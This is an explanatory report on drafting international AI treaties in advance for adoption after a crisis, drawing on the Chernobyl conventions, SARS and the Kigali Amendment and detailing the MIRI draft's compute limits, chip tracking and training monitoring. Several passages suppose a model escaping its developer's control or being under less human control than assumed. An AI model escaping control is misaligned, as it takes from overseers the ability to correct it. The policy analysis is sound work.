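# International AI treaty texts drafted in advance for adoption after an emergency

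## What a prepared treaty text is and why some propose writing one for AI

A prepared text is a treaty, protocol or other agreement drafted before an emergency so that states can adopt it afterwards. The practice is familiar from arms control, trade, finance and environmental law, and some analysts now want the same for artificial intelligence. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a research paper published in March by the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that governments will not agree on binding rules for advanced AI under present conditions. It argues that an AI disaster might briefly change those conditions, and proposes having treaty language ready for that moment.

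### The argument from deadlock

Proponents of a prepared text start with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They argue that an international agreement offers the United States little, because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification (checking that other parties are keeping an agreement) that would show outsiders confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both governments are also competing for AI that would give its owner an advantage no rival could match.

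Other states do not make up for this. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the European Union has shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness, the British government promised AI regulation and then sought American investment, and many developing countries care more about getting chips and models than about imposing restraints. The UN works largely by consensus, which pulls a text towards what the least willing member will accept, and it has few ways to enforce the result.

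Governments also have far less money to oversee AI than companies have to build it. Industry forecasts put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026. The EU allotted €1 billion to enforcing and implementing its AI Act, and the UK gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. Regulators on budgets like these depend on what developers choose to show them. Governments have no common source of facts that they all trust, so they could not easily settle disputes over whether a model is dangerous or whether a rival has broken its commitments.

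A crisis could loosen several of these constraints at once. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a rare, highly visible shock that concentrates harm and holds attention. For AI, it might be a chain of failures that freezes financial markets, or the discovery that a model is under much less human control than everyone had assumed. After such a shock, leaders work to shorter deadlines, some officials and experts gain temporary power to bypass the people who normally block decisions, and doing nothing starts to look worse than cooperating. The crisis window is the limited period in which governments will accept measures they refused before. It closes when attention fades, established interests resume their resistance, or another crisis arrives.

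Many crises create no opportunity for international agreement. Chatham House concludes from its case studies of earlier crises that the productive ones have a clear cause, hurt all the major powers alike, and occur in a field where working institutions already exist. COVID-19 was large and urgent, but it left few lasting international arrangements. An AI disaster would look more like COVID-19 than the 2008 banking collapse if Washington and Beijing disputed its origin or if it hurt only one of them.

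If an emergency makes governments briefly willing to agree on a treaty, negotiators who start without a draft may still be arguing over definitions when that willingness fades. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties, which governments draft in calm conditions and hold until they are needed. They point to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cut a class of refrigerant gases and had existed as a draft for years before enough governments wanted it. They also recommend modules, self-contained parts of a prepared text that states can adopt without the rest. A set of modules is safer than a single document because nobody knows what the emergency will be, and an AI-designed pathogen would call for different duties than a market crash.

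Alongside a prepared text, states can agree on "red lines", kinds or levels of risk that they declare unacceptable beforehand, so that crossing one triggers a response they have already worked out. Institutions can also use crisis arrangements under their own mandates, without a new agreement between states. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, could extend its existing ones to shocks caused by AI systems.

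Wilkinson and colleagues want states to align on a draft's key obligations, and in general terms on compliance, before any crisis, but they also hold that the same states cannot agree on binding rules now. They try to resolve this difficulty by separating agreement on wording from formal commitment. Officials would discuss a non-binding draft and leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty for the approval phase. That seems workable for definitions, reporting duties and the design of institutions, but it helps much less with verification. China will not concede access to model weights, and if the draft leaves that question open, negotiators will have to settle it when they have the least time.

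### Ideas that wait for a crisis

The reasoning is much older than AI policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon asked why some proposals reach the top of a government's agenda while others that are no worse never do. From nearly 250 interviews with people in and around US health and transport policy, he concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Accidents or statistics draw attention to problems. Specialists work on proposals for years, often with no particular problem in view. Political will shifts with elections and the public mood. Major change becomes likely when all three come together in what Kingdon called a policy window. People he called policy entrepreneurs wait to attach a proposal they favour to whatever problem comes along. The proposal has to exist already because a window rarely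 stays open long enough to develop one.

The economist Milton Friedman made the same point in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He saw his job as keeping alternatives alive until politicians needed them.

In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on global AI governance, the international lawyer Chesterman (2026) argues that major change in the institutions of world order requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He acknowledges that states sometimes act quickly without a catastrophe of that size, as they did on the ozone layer. But he warns that action remains difficult on climate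 change, where the science is fairly settled and the harm arrives slowly.

The case for preparing a treaty text depends on two claims that need separate evidence. The first, that big reforms tend to follow disasters, is well supported. The second, that a text written beforehand changes what happens next, is harder to show because a crisis also drives people to write quickly. Allied officials, for example, drafted much of the UN Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, during the war. Kingdon's evidence bears on the second claim, but it comes from one country with one legislature. An AI treaty would need a problem, a proposal and political will to coincide in several countries at about the same time. Friedman described a strategy he hoped would work but offered no test of it.

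### How a treaty normally comes about

Most of the rules for making treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A government, a secretariat or a committee of experts might write the first draft. Delegations then negotiate it line by line, putting square brackets around wording they have not agreed on or mean to fill in later. Once they have dealt with the brackets, states adopt the text, which fixes the wording. At an international conference, adoption requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless they choose another rule. In practice, states in many negotiations insist on consensus.

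Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state to its duties. For most large treaties, signing doesn't either, although a state that has signed must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. States consent to be bound by these treaties through ratification, a formal act that usually follows some domestic approval. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve.

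Even after states consent to a treaty, it does not bind them until it enters into force. The text sets the condition for this, most often a number of ratifications. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed sixty. States adopted it in July 1998, and it entered into force in July 2002. States in a hurry can agree on provisional application, which means applying a treaty before it enters into force.

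Drafters can also split the content between a framework convention, which sets general aims and creates bodies, and protocols, which are separate agreements that contain specific duties and that states usually add later. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer required little beyond research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added required cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals two years later.

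### Degrees of readiness

A prepared text saves more of these steps the further it had progressed before the emergency. Most cases fall into one of five levels.

| Level of readiness | What exists before the crisis | What it saves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private draft | Treaty language by scholars or campaigners | Part of the drafting | Negotiation and every later step |
| Expert draft with officials involved | A text that governments have seen and commented on | Drafting, and some early negotiation | Most of the negotiation and every later step |
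| Non-binding guidelines agreed by states | Substance that governments accept as advice | Drafting, and much of the argument over substance | Turning advice into duties, then adoption and every later step |
| Negotiated but unsigned text | Wording that delegations have largely settled | Drafting and most or all of the negotiation | Any last disputes, adoption if still outstanding, signature, ratification, entry into force |
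| Signed text awaiting a condition | A treaty that states have adopted and signed | Everything up to signature, and often many ratifications | The missing ratifications or other trigger |

A privately written draft treaty can save negotiators less work than its length suggests. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament specialists completed a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which Costa Rica submitted to the United Nations. When states negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, they wrote a much shorter text that was structured differently.

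Official involvement helps, but a treaty can still take years. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts elected by the General Assembly, finished a draft statute for an international criminal court in 1994, after receiving comments from governments. War in the former Yugoslavia and genocide in Rwanda had given those governments strong reasons to act, but they took four years to adopt a statute and four more to bring it into force. The IAEA was further along when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, because its guidelines on nuclear accidents already contained much of the substance a treaty would need.

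Even a complete or nearly complete treaty text can fail to take effect. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, and by 2001 their chairman had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. The United States rejected it that July. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans that autumn did not revive it, even though they were a biological attack and the text was nearly complete. States adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and began to sign it in September 1996, but it enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

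The scale measures how much work a text saves, not how willing states are to adopt it. Each higher level also requires more agreement before an emergency, which states lack on AI. If the Chatham House diagnosis is right, the AI texts that could be written soonest would save the least time.

### AI diplomacy in December 2026

International rules on AI remain, in Chesterman's words, "overwhelmingly non-binding". He cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and that a hundred other states had joined none.

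On September 21, 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Two days later, at a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such agreements are close to what Chatham House means by a module. The United States took a different approach that month, when President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

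On November 9 President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signers promise a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks, publication of non-sensitive evaluation findings, and faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control. The Call is a declaration, so there is nothing to ratify, and it contains no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signers commit only to exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", not to creating a standing body for incident reports.

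The list of signers grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the first-day version, lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and listed nine companies. Two weeks after that, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed as of November 10, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

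The Canadian version of the declaration calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "verification". The addition may have been a late edit or a slip. Including verification commits nobody to much in a declaration, but it would be the hardest of the four items in a treaty.

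The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further on November 23, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, when he called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wants in it: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that could not otherwise take part. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so meeting that deadline will fall to his successor. The framework's legal form is also undecided. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres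 asked the Security Council the next day for negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" for autonomous weapons, but for AI risk in general he asked for a "framework", which could mean anything from a treaty to a set of common standards.

All of this happened without a shock on the scale Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind, which is slight evidence against the most pessimistic view of the deadlock. But there are still no binding duties, and no sign that the United States and China would accept them together. A one-year timetable makes draft language more valuable, because someone will have to propose a first text.

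Who should write such a text is already in dispute. When the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, 111 of the countries that came were new to talks about AI, according to a count Guterres gave in Bridgetown, reported by allAfrica. A small group of specialists from a few rich states could write faster than a forum of that size, but would have a weaker claim to speak for its members. There is also dispute about how quickly a text would become outdated. A rule may apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold, and a threshold that picks out the most dangerous systems in one year may miss them a few years later. The third dispute is about publicity. Companies and governments that can read a text years ahead have time to organise against it, and the surprise that makes a crisis window useful is lost. In reply, Kingdon's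 work suggests that proposals usually need a long period of what he called "softening up", in which people hear an idea so often that it stops seeming strange.

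## Cases in which a text was ready before the crisis: Chernobyl, SARS and the Kigali Amendment

The two nuclear accident conventions of 1986 are the best historical evidence that preparing a treaty text in advance can work. The notification convention obliges states to warn others when a nuclear accident may affect them, and the assistance convention sets the terms on which they help each other afterwards. The IAEA's non-binding guidelines already covered both subjects when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and states adopted both treaties five months later.

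### Why states stopped at guidelines

The IAEA had a plan for arranging help after a radiation accident from 1959, decades before Chernobyl, and in 1963 it signed a mutual assistance agreement with four Nordic states, according to *Multilateral conventions* (Watanabe, 1987). In 1967 the agency circulated model agreements so that other members could do the same. Almost twenty years later, the Nordic agreement was still the only one of its type between the agency and its members, according to *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia* (Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh Phuong, 1986), an article by three IAEA officials.

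The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led the United States to legislate on emergency planning, but international action was slower. The United States made a proposal in 1981, and in February 1982 the IAEA's Board of Governors, its executive body of about 35 states, asked for a study of mutual assistance. That study led to the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984; INFCIRC/310). The agency then published its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985; INFCIRC/321), which deals with warning neighbouring states. Three Mile Island probably influenced both, although INFCIRC/310 cites only the Board's resolution as its origin.

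INFCIRC/310 was meant to provide terms that governments could copy into bilateral or regional agreements, or that a state in trouble and a state offering help could agree to during an emergency. The second use is a small-scale example of a text prepared before a crisis.

Governments had several reasons to go no further. Collins and colleagues blame a common attitude that technical guidance is good to have in case anyone needs it, but that probably nobody ever will. They add that such documents tend to go unused. The countries with most to fear from a neighbour's reactor also had another option, because European states had been signing bilateral agreements on notification and assistance since 1977. INFCIRC/321 was written for such neighbours, not as the basis of a worldwide treaty. INFCIRC/310 states that accepting its terms does not oblige any state to give or request help.

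The American expert at the 1986 negotiations said his government had wanted conventions for some time, but other states had not been ready to adopt them until the previous few months. If he was right, the guidelines were the most that governments would accept while a serious accident seemed unlikely.

### From the explosion to a treaty in 153 days

| Date | Event | Days since the accident |
|---|---|---|
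| April 26, 1986 | The reactor explodes | 0 |
| May 21 | The IAEA Board asks for drafts of two agreements | 25 |
| June 13 | The Board requests a special session of the General Conference, in which all members sit | 48 |
| July 21 | Government experts begin negotiating in Vienna | 86 |
| August 15 | The experts approve both drafts by consensus | 111 |
| September 26 | The General Conference adopts both conventions and opens them for signature | 153 |
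| October 27 | The notification convention enters into force | 184 |
| February 26, 1987 | The assistance convention enters into force | 306 |

The Soviet Union had not warned its neighbours. Monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on April 28, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. In May, the IAEA Board told the drafters to take both sets of guidelines into account. The agency's staff then wrote working drafts for the experts to start from.

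Experts from 62 states and representatives of ten international organisations attended the meeting in Vienna, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), which contains both drafts and a record of the last day's debate. Nineteen states had sent experts or observers to the meeting that worked on the INFCIRC/321 guidelines two years earlier, and all but South Africa returned to negotiate the treaty.

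The negotiation took 26 days. Governments then had six weeks to study the experts' text, and the General Conference adopted the notification convention essentially unchanged, with the blank dates filled in.

An unusually low threshold for entry into force also saved time. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) takes effect thirty days after three states consent to be bound, which they can do by signing, without ratifying. Three states did so on the first day. Argentina's expert had objected that a government might bind itself unintentionally by signing, and that three was a worryingly small number. The assistance convention has the same clause, but took four months longer to get the consent of three states.

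Other states joined despite the speed of the process. About 60 had signed by the time the IAEA reported to the General Assembly that autumn, according to the United Nations record. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* puts the current number of parties at 136, including several international organisations.

### What happened to the duty to report

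The IAEA later published the guidelines, the working drafts and the final conventions together as No. 14 in its Legal Series, which suggests it saw them as closely connected. The substance changed between the guidelines and the final conventions, for example in the rule on which accidents a state must report.

INFCIRC/321 covered any actual or potential release of radioactive material that had crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The convention keeps that phrase almost intact, adding "for another State", and applies when a release has occurred or is likely to occur. It makes the rule legally binding and extends it beyond neighbours to any state that an accident might physically affect. It also lists the facilities and activities covered, from reactors and waste sites to nuclear fuel transport and spacecraft power sources.

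The convention also left out a practical test that was in the guidelines, INFCIRC/321. The guidelines assumed that each nuclear plant had an emergency plan and a planning zone around the plant. If the plan required the operator to alert authorities outside the plant, and the zone crossed a border, the neighbouring state was to be told at once. Officials did not have to decide whether the release was "significant". Under the convention, the government of the country where the accident happens makes that judgement, at least at first, and it may have the strongest reason to play the accident down.

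Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed that a state should also have to report any accident serious enough for it to take emergency measures to protect its own population, but other delegations would not accept this. The Swiss expert pointed out that European governments had applied the same international radiation standards in very different ways after Chernobyl, so they would probably disagree about what was significant too. Canada and Portugal also wanted a clearer threshold. The Dutch expert accepted the text on the understanding that an accident requiring extensive protective measures at home would count, but the convention doesn't include that understanding.

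The negotiators spent much of their time on whether states should report accidents with nuclear weapons, which the guidelines had not addressed. On August 11 Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed covering every nuclear accident that could affect other countries, whatever its source. The United States refused, citing national security, and its expert argued that weapons accidents posed too small a risk to justify detailed duties. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report.

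Until August 14 the American expert had instructions to oppose any explicit or implicit reference to weapons activities. On the last day the experts agreed on an additional article under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not otherwise cover. The American, British, Chinese and Soviet experts indicated that their governments were willing to use it. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), which governments prepared for the September session, takes note of such declarations without making them binding.

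The convention covers military reactors and other military facilities on its list, which the Swiss expert called the first multilateral treaty coverage of its kind. The Australian expert counted only three of the five nuclear-weapon states as supporters of the broadest coverage at the start, and he praised the other two for how much they had changed their positions. The crisis led governments that were guarding military secrets to make a real concession, but the convention only permits them to report accidents involving the weapons themselves and does not require it.

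Some of the less contested provisions changed as well:

| Subject | 1985 guidelines | 1986 notification convention |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | Reachable around the clock, with frequent tests of the lines | Reachable around the clock, with no duty to test the lines |
| Facts to send after an accident | The facility, the nature of the accident, the release, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures | The same, plus the known or suspected cause and the predicted behaviour of the release, as far as the state has this information |
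| Confidentiality | States keep all the information confidential | States may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |
| Joint planning | A chapter on shared plans, exercises, compatible protective measures and evacuation across borders | States "may consider" further agreements among themselves |

The convention's largest omission from the guidelines was joint planning. Iran's expert argued that a warning would be useful only to countries that had already planned how to respond. He asked for the article on further agreements to mention advance emergency planning and offered to drop the word "emergency", but the American expert still opposed it. Argentina's expert complained that the drafters had also removed an article requiring affected countries to share their contamination readings, which would have helped others follow the fallout's spread. On the whole, the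 convention kept the guidelines' provisions on what a government should do after an accident but dropped most of those on preparing for one.

The assistance convention stayed closer to its model. Both texts put the requesting state in overall charge of operations on its territory and make it responsible for claims against the helpers. The convention adds an exception for wilful misconduct and allows states to opt out of the rules on liability and immunities. It also softens the rule on payment. Under INFCIRC/310, the requesting state was to reimburse its helpers unless they agreed otherwise, while under the convention helpers must consider the needs of developing countries and where the accident began when deciding whether to charge.

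As in the guidelines, no state has to help. Governments must answer requests promptly and tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could provide.

Luxembourg, which had no reactors but had a large nuclear plant just across its border, objected that under the assistance convention a country could cause an accident, help a neighbour deal with the contamination and then bill the neighbour for the help. Its expert doubted that his government would sign. By August 1987 Luxembourg had signed the notification convention but not the assistance convention, according to the lists in Watanabe.

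### How much of the speed came from the guidelines

Australia's expert at the talks called the IAEA staff's drafts "invaluable", although Chile's expert noted that the final texts were more comprehensive. The guidelines gave the drafters a working definition of a reportable accident, a list of the facts to send and most of the structure of the assistance convention. Without them, the experts could hardly have finished in 26 days while also arguing about nuclear weapons.

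But the guidelines, and the model agreements before them, had not led to a treaty on their own. Ireland's expert attributed the pace to the shock of Chernobyl, which had made governments and the public aware of the possible effects of a major accident. The IAEA also mattered a great deal because it had a board that could meet within weeks, lawyers and engineers who knew the subject, and a General Conference with the authority to adopt a treaty.

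Another IAEA treaty helps to separate these causes. In 1972 the agency issued recommendations on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, and by 1975 states had recognised that a convention might be useful. They adopted one in 1979, and it entered into force in February 1987. As in 1986, the IAEA was involved and non-binding advice already existed, but there was no comparable shock. The comparison is inexact because this treaty needed 21 ratifications to enter into force, instead of three consents. Even so, adoption took four years from that recognition, compared with five months from the accident in 1986, so the shock probably did more than the draft to speed up adoption.

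The duties in the 1986 conventions were also modest. Neither treaty provides for inspections, makes a state pay for the damage it causes abroad, or limits how a country builds or runs its reactors. The Belgian and American experts were keen that the treaties not require more IAEA funding. Austria's expert, who wanted rules on state responsibility, said turning the guidelines into treaties had taken considerable political will, but he found the compromise rather disappointing.

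Chatham House credits Chernobyl with bringing about agreement on international nuclear safety norms. Within months of the accident, states did agree on rules for warning and assisting each other, but agreement on the safety of the reactors themselves took longer. Here too there was written material to start from, as the IAEA had been publishing non-binding safety codes since the 1970s. But these rules concerned how a country runs its power stations, and states did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, eight years after the accident.

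### SARS and the half-finished health regulations

The International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's (WHO) binding rules on the international spread of disease. In the early 1990s they required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments often did not report even these, because other countries tended to respond with bans on trade and travel. Such bans caused India heavy losses after an outbreak of plague in 1994. The following year the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, asked for the regulations to be revised.

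WHO circulated a provisional draft of the revision in 1998. Governments would report syndromes, such as severe fever with bleeding, instead of named diseases, so that they could give warning before a laboratory identified the cause. A trial in several countries showed that syndromes were a poor guide to which outbreaks threatened other states. WHO gave up the approach, and the revision lost momentum. By 2002, WHO staff thought governments should instead report any event that might become a "public health emergency of international concern", using a short series of questions to decide.

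SARS, a respiratory disease caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. The existing regulations did not require it to, because SARS was not one of the three diseases they covered. WHO issued a global alert on March 12 and declared the outbreak contained in July, by which time about 8,100 people had fallen ill and 774 had died. During the outbreak, WHO relied heavily on unofficial reports and advised travellers to avoid certain places, although the regulations gave it no clear authority to do either.

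In May 2003 the Assembly set up a working group of governments to finish the revision. WHO circulated a new draft in January 2004, and the Assembly adopted the final text on May 23, 2005, twenty-six months after the global alert. The regulations entered into force in June 2007.

The case is weaker evidence for a ready text than its dates suggest, because eight years of preparation before SARS had not produced one. WHO mostly learned from the 1998 draft what would not work, and governments negotiated over a text that the staff wrote after the outbreak. The preparation did supply a mandate to revise the regulations, a team that knew the problems, and the idea of reporting emergencies of any kind, which became the core of the final text. SARS then gave governments a reason to accept it, and helped them accept a rule that WHO may act on unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to verify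 them. The 1986 notification convention gives the IAEA no comparable power to question a government that stays silent.

The slower pace did not ruin the revision, partly because governments were still worried about a pandemic when they negotiated the final text. Outbreaks of a dangerous bird flu had been spreading through Asia since late 2003.

### The Kigali Amendment, which had no crisis

Chatham House's main example of an off-the-shelf treaty is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which commits countries to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the early draft as US-led and say it sped up agreement on protecting the ozone layer.

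Drafting of the Kigali Amendment began years before its adoption. Two small island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed the first amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted theirs later that year. Industry had adopted HFCs as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals because they do little harm to the ozone layer. Governments wanted to cut them because they are powerful greenhouse gases.

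No crisis preceded the Kigali Amendment, which is the more serious difficulty for the Chatham House argument. The sponsors resubmitted their proposals year after year, while India, China and several Gulf states resisted. Opponents argued that HFCs should be handled in the UN climate negotiations, and worried about the cost of substitutes in hot countries where demand for air conditioning was growing fast.

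Ordinary diplomacy gradually wore down this resistance. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in June 2013 to work together on phasing down HFCs, and India proposed its own amendment in 2015. That November, the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Dubai and agreed to work towards an amendment the following year. They adopted one in Kigali, Rwanda, on October 15, 2016, and it entered into force at the start of 2019. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, informal discussions alongside the official ones helped because delegates could explore ideas without committing their governments.

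The early drafts contributed the basic design, in which countries cut HFCs in steps from a baseline and developing countries start later. Over seven years of discussion, negotiators became familiar with that design and learned what the objections were. The most contested figures were settled late, and nobody could have predicted in 2009 what each government would demand. Most developing countries agreed to freeze their HFC consumption in 2024, while India, Pakistan and several Gulf states obtained a delay until 2028.

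The existing Montreal Protocol also made the amendment much easier to adopt. Every UN member state already belonged to it, and it had a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. Negotiators were adding a new group of chemicals to a system that governments had used successfully for decades. Kigali shows that a draft can still be useful after years of opposition, but it isn't evidence that a draft helps governments act quickly after a disaster.

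### What the cases have in common

Only the nuclear conventions combined a sudden shock with written material that negotiators could turn into a treaty at once. SARS revived an unfinished revision of the health regulations, and the Kigali proposal was finished but not adopted until the politics changed. One good example is weak support for a general rule, particularly since failures such as the biological weapons protocol of 2001 are easy to overlook.

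In all three successes, an existing organisation or treaty system maintained the text. Its staff knew the history, and its members had a regular place to meet and an accepted way to make decisions. AI has no comparable organisation, so a prepared AI treaty might have to create both the duties and the body that oversees them, which the drafters in 1986 did not have to do.

The subject of the text mattered too. The closest AI equivalent to the notification convention would be a promise to warn other countries quickly about a dangerous incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Governments might accept that after a scare, and the nuclear text offers a model for much of it, including contact points, a list of facts to send and a low threshold for entry into force. Copying its trigger would be risky, however, because a government or company that can decide for itself whether an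 incident is significant can postpone the warning when other countries need it most. INFCIRC/321 partly addressed this problem by tying the duty to notify to an alarm that the operator's own emergency plan already required. An AI text could similarly tie notification to the emergency procedures that developers have already adopted.

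## The AI treaty drafts that already exist

Unlike the IAEA's guidelines, the main texts for limiting advanced AI have no official standing, because private researchers and campaigners wrote them. The most detailed is a draft agreement by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop everyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until developers could build it safely, which might take decades.

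The team offers the text as an example. They expect governments to split its contents among several agreements, and they describe its numbers as best guesses. They acknowledge that "there does not yet exist the political will" to put it into effect, but MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, for example after a crisis or a near miss.

### The ban and the limits on training

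Article I bans parties from developing or deploying ASI and requires them to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. Because nobody knows how close to ASI developers can safely get, it also bans activities that "materially advance toward ASI". Article II defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a system against that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the agreed limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI.

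Article IV limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs when it trains a model. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones need neither. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

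The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Under the agreement, people could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

Article III gives control to an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, and either country can veto its decisions. Its Director-General can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

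To get approval for a monitored run, a developer must disclose its training code, its data and the computation it expects to use. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only techniques on an official whitelist. The technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also grant exemptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

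### Finding and watching the chips

The draft relies mostly on hardware to check compliance with its training limits. It measures hardware against the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Under Article V, any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that its government has declared. Owners keep their chips and can use them for permitted work.

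The team chose 16 so that a hidden cluster would be too slow to matter. At the low numerical precision now common in training, an H100 can theoretically perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them running at half that speed would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, but two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. To stop people from splitting a large cluster into small ones, the draft counts chips as a single cluster if they share a site, have a fast enough connection or work on the same task.

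Governments have 120 days from entry into force to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary and submit a register. They must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

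Article VI extends the tracking to new chips. The industry's small number of suppliers makes this easier. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only source of a machine TSMC needs. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output.

Under Article VII, monitors watch how the declared chips are used. They can install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the work to see whether the operator described it truthfully. They can also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training a model requires much faster connections than running a finished one. If monitors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. Inspectors have to be there in person because secure monitoring devices inside the chips are probably two to five years away.

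This system is designed to detect training. In August 2025 the team judged that existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of ASI just by running. That judgement is now much less plausible because AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. An agreement signed today would probably have to monitor inference too, which the team considers much harder.

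### Restricting research

Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would not have to report it. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

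Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body sorts this research into "controlled" work, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" work, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

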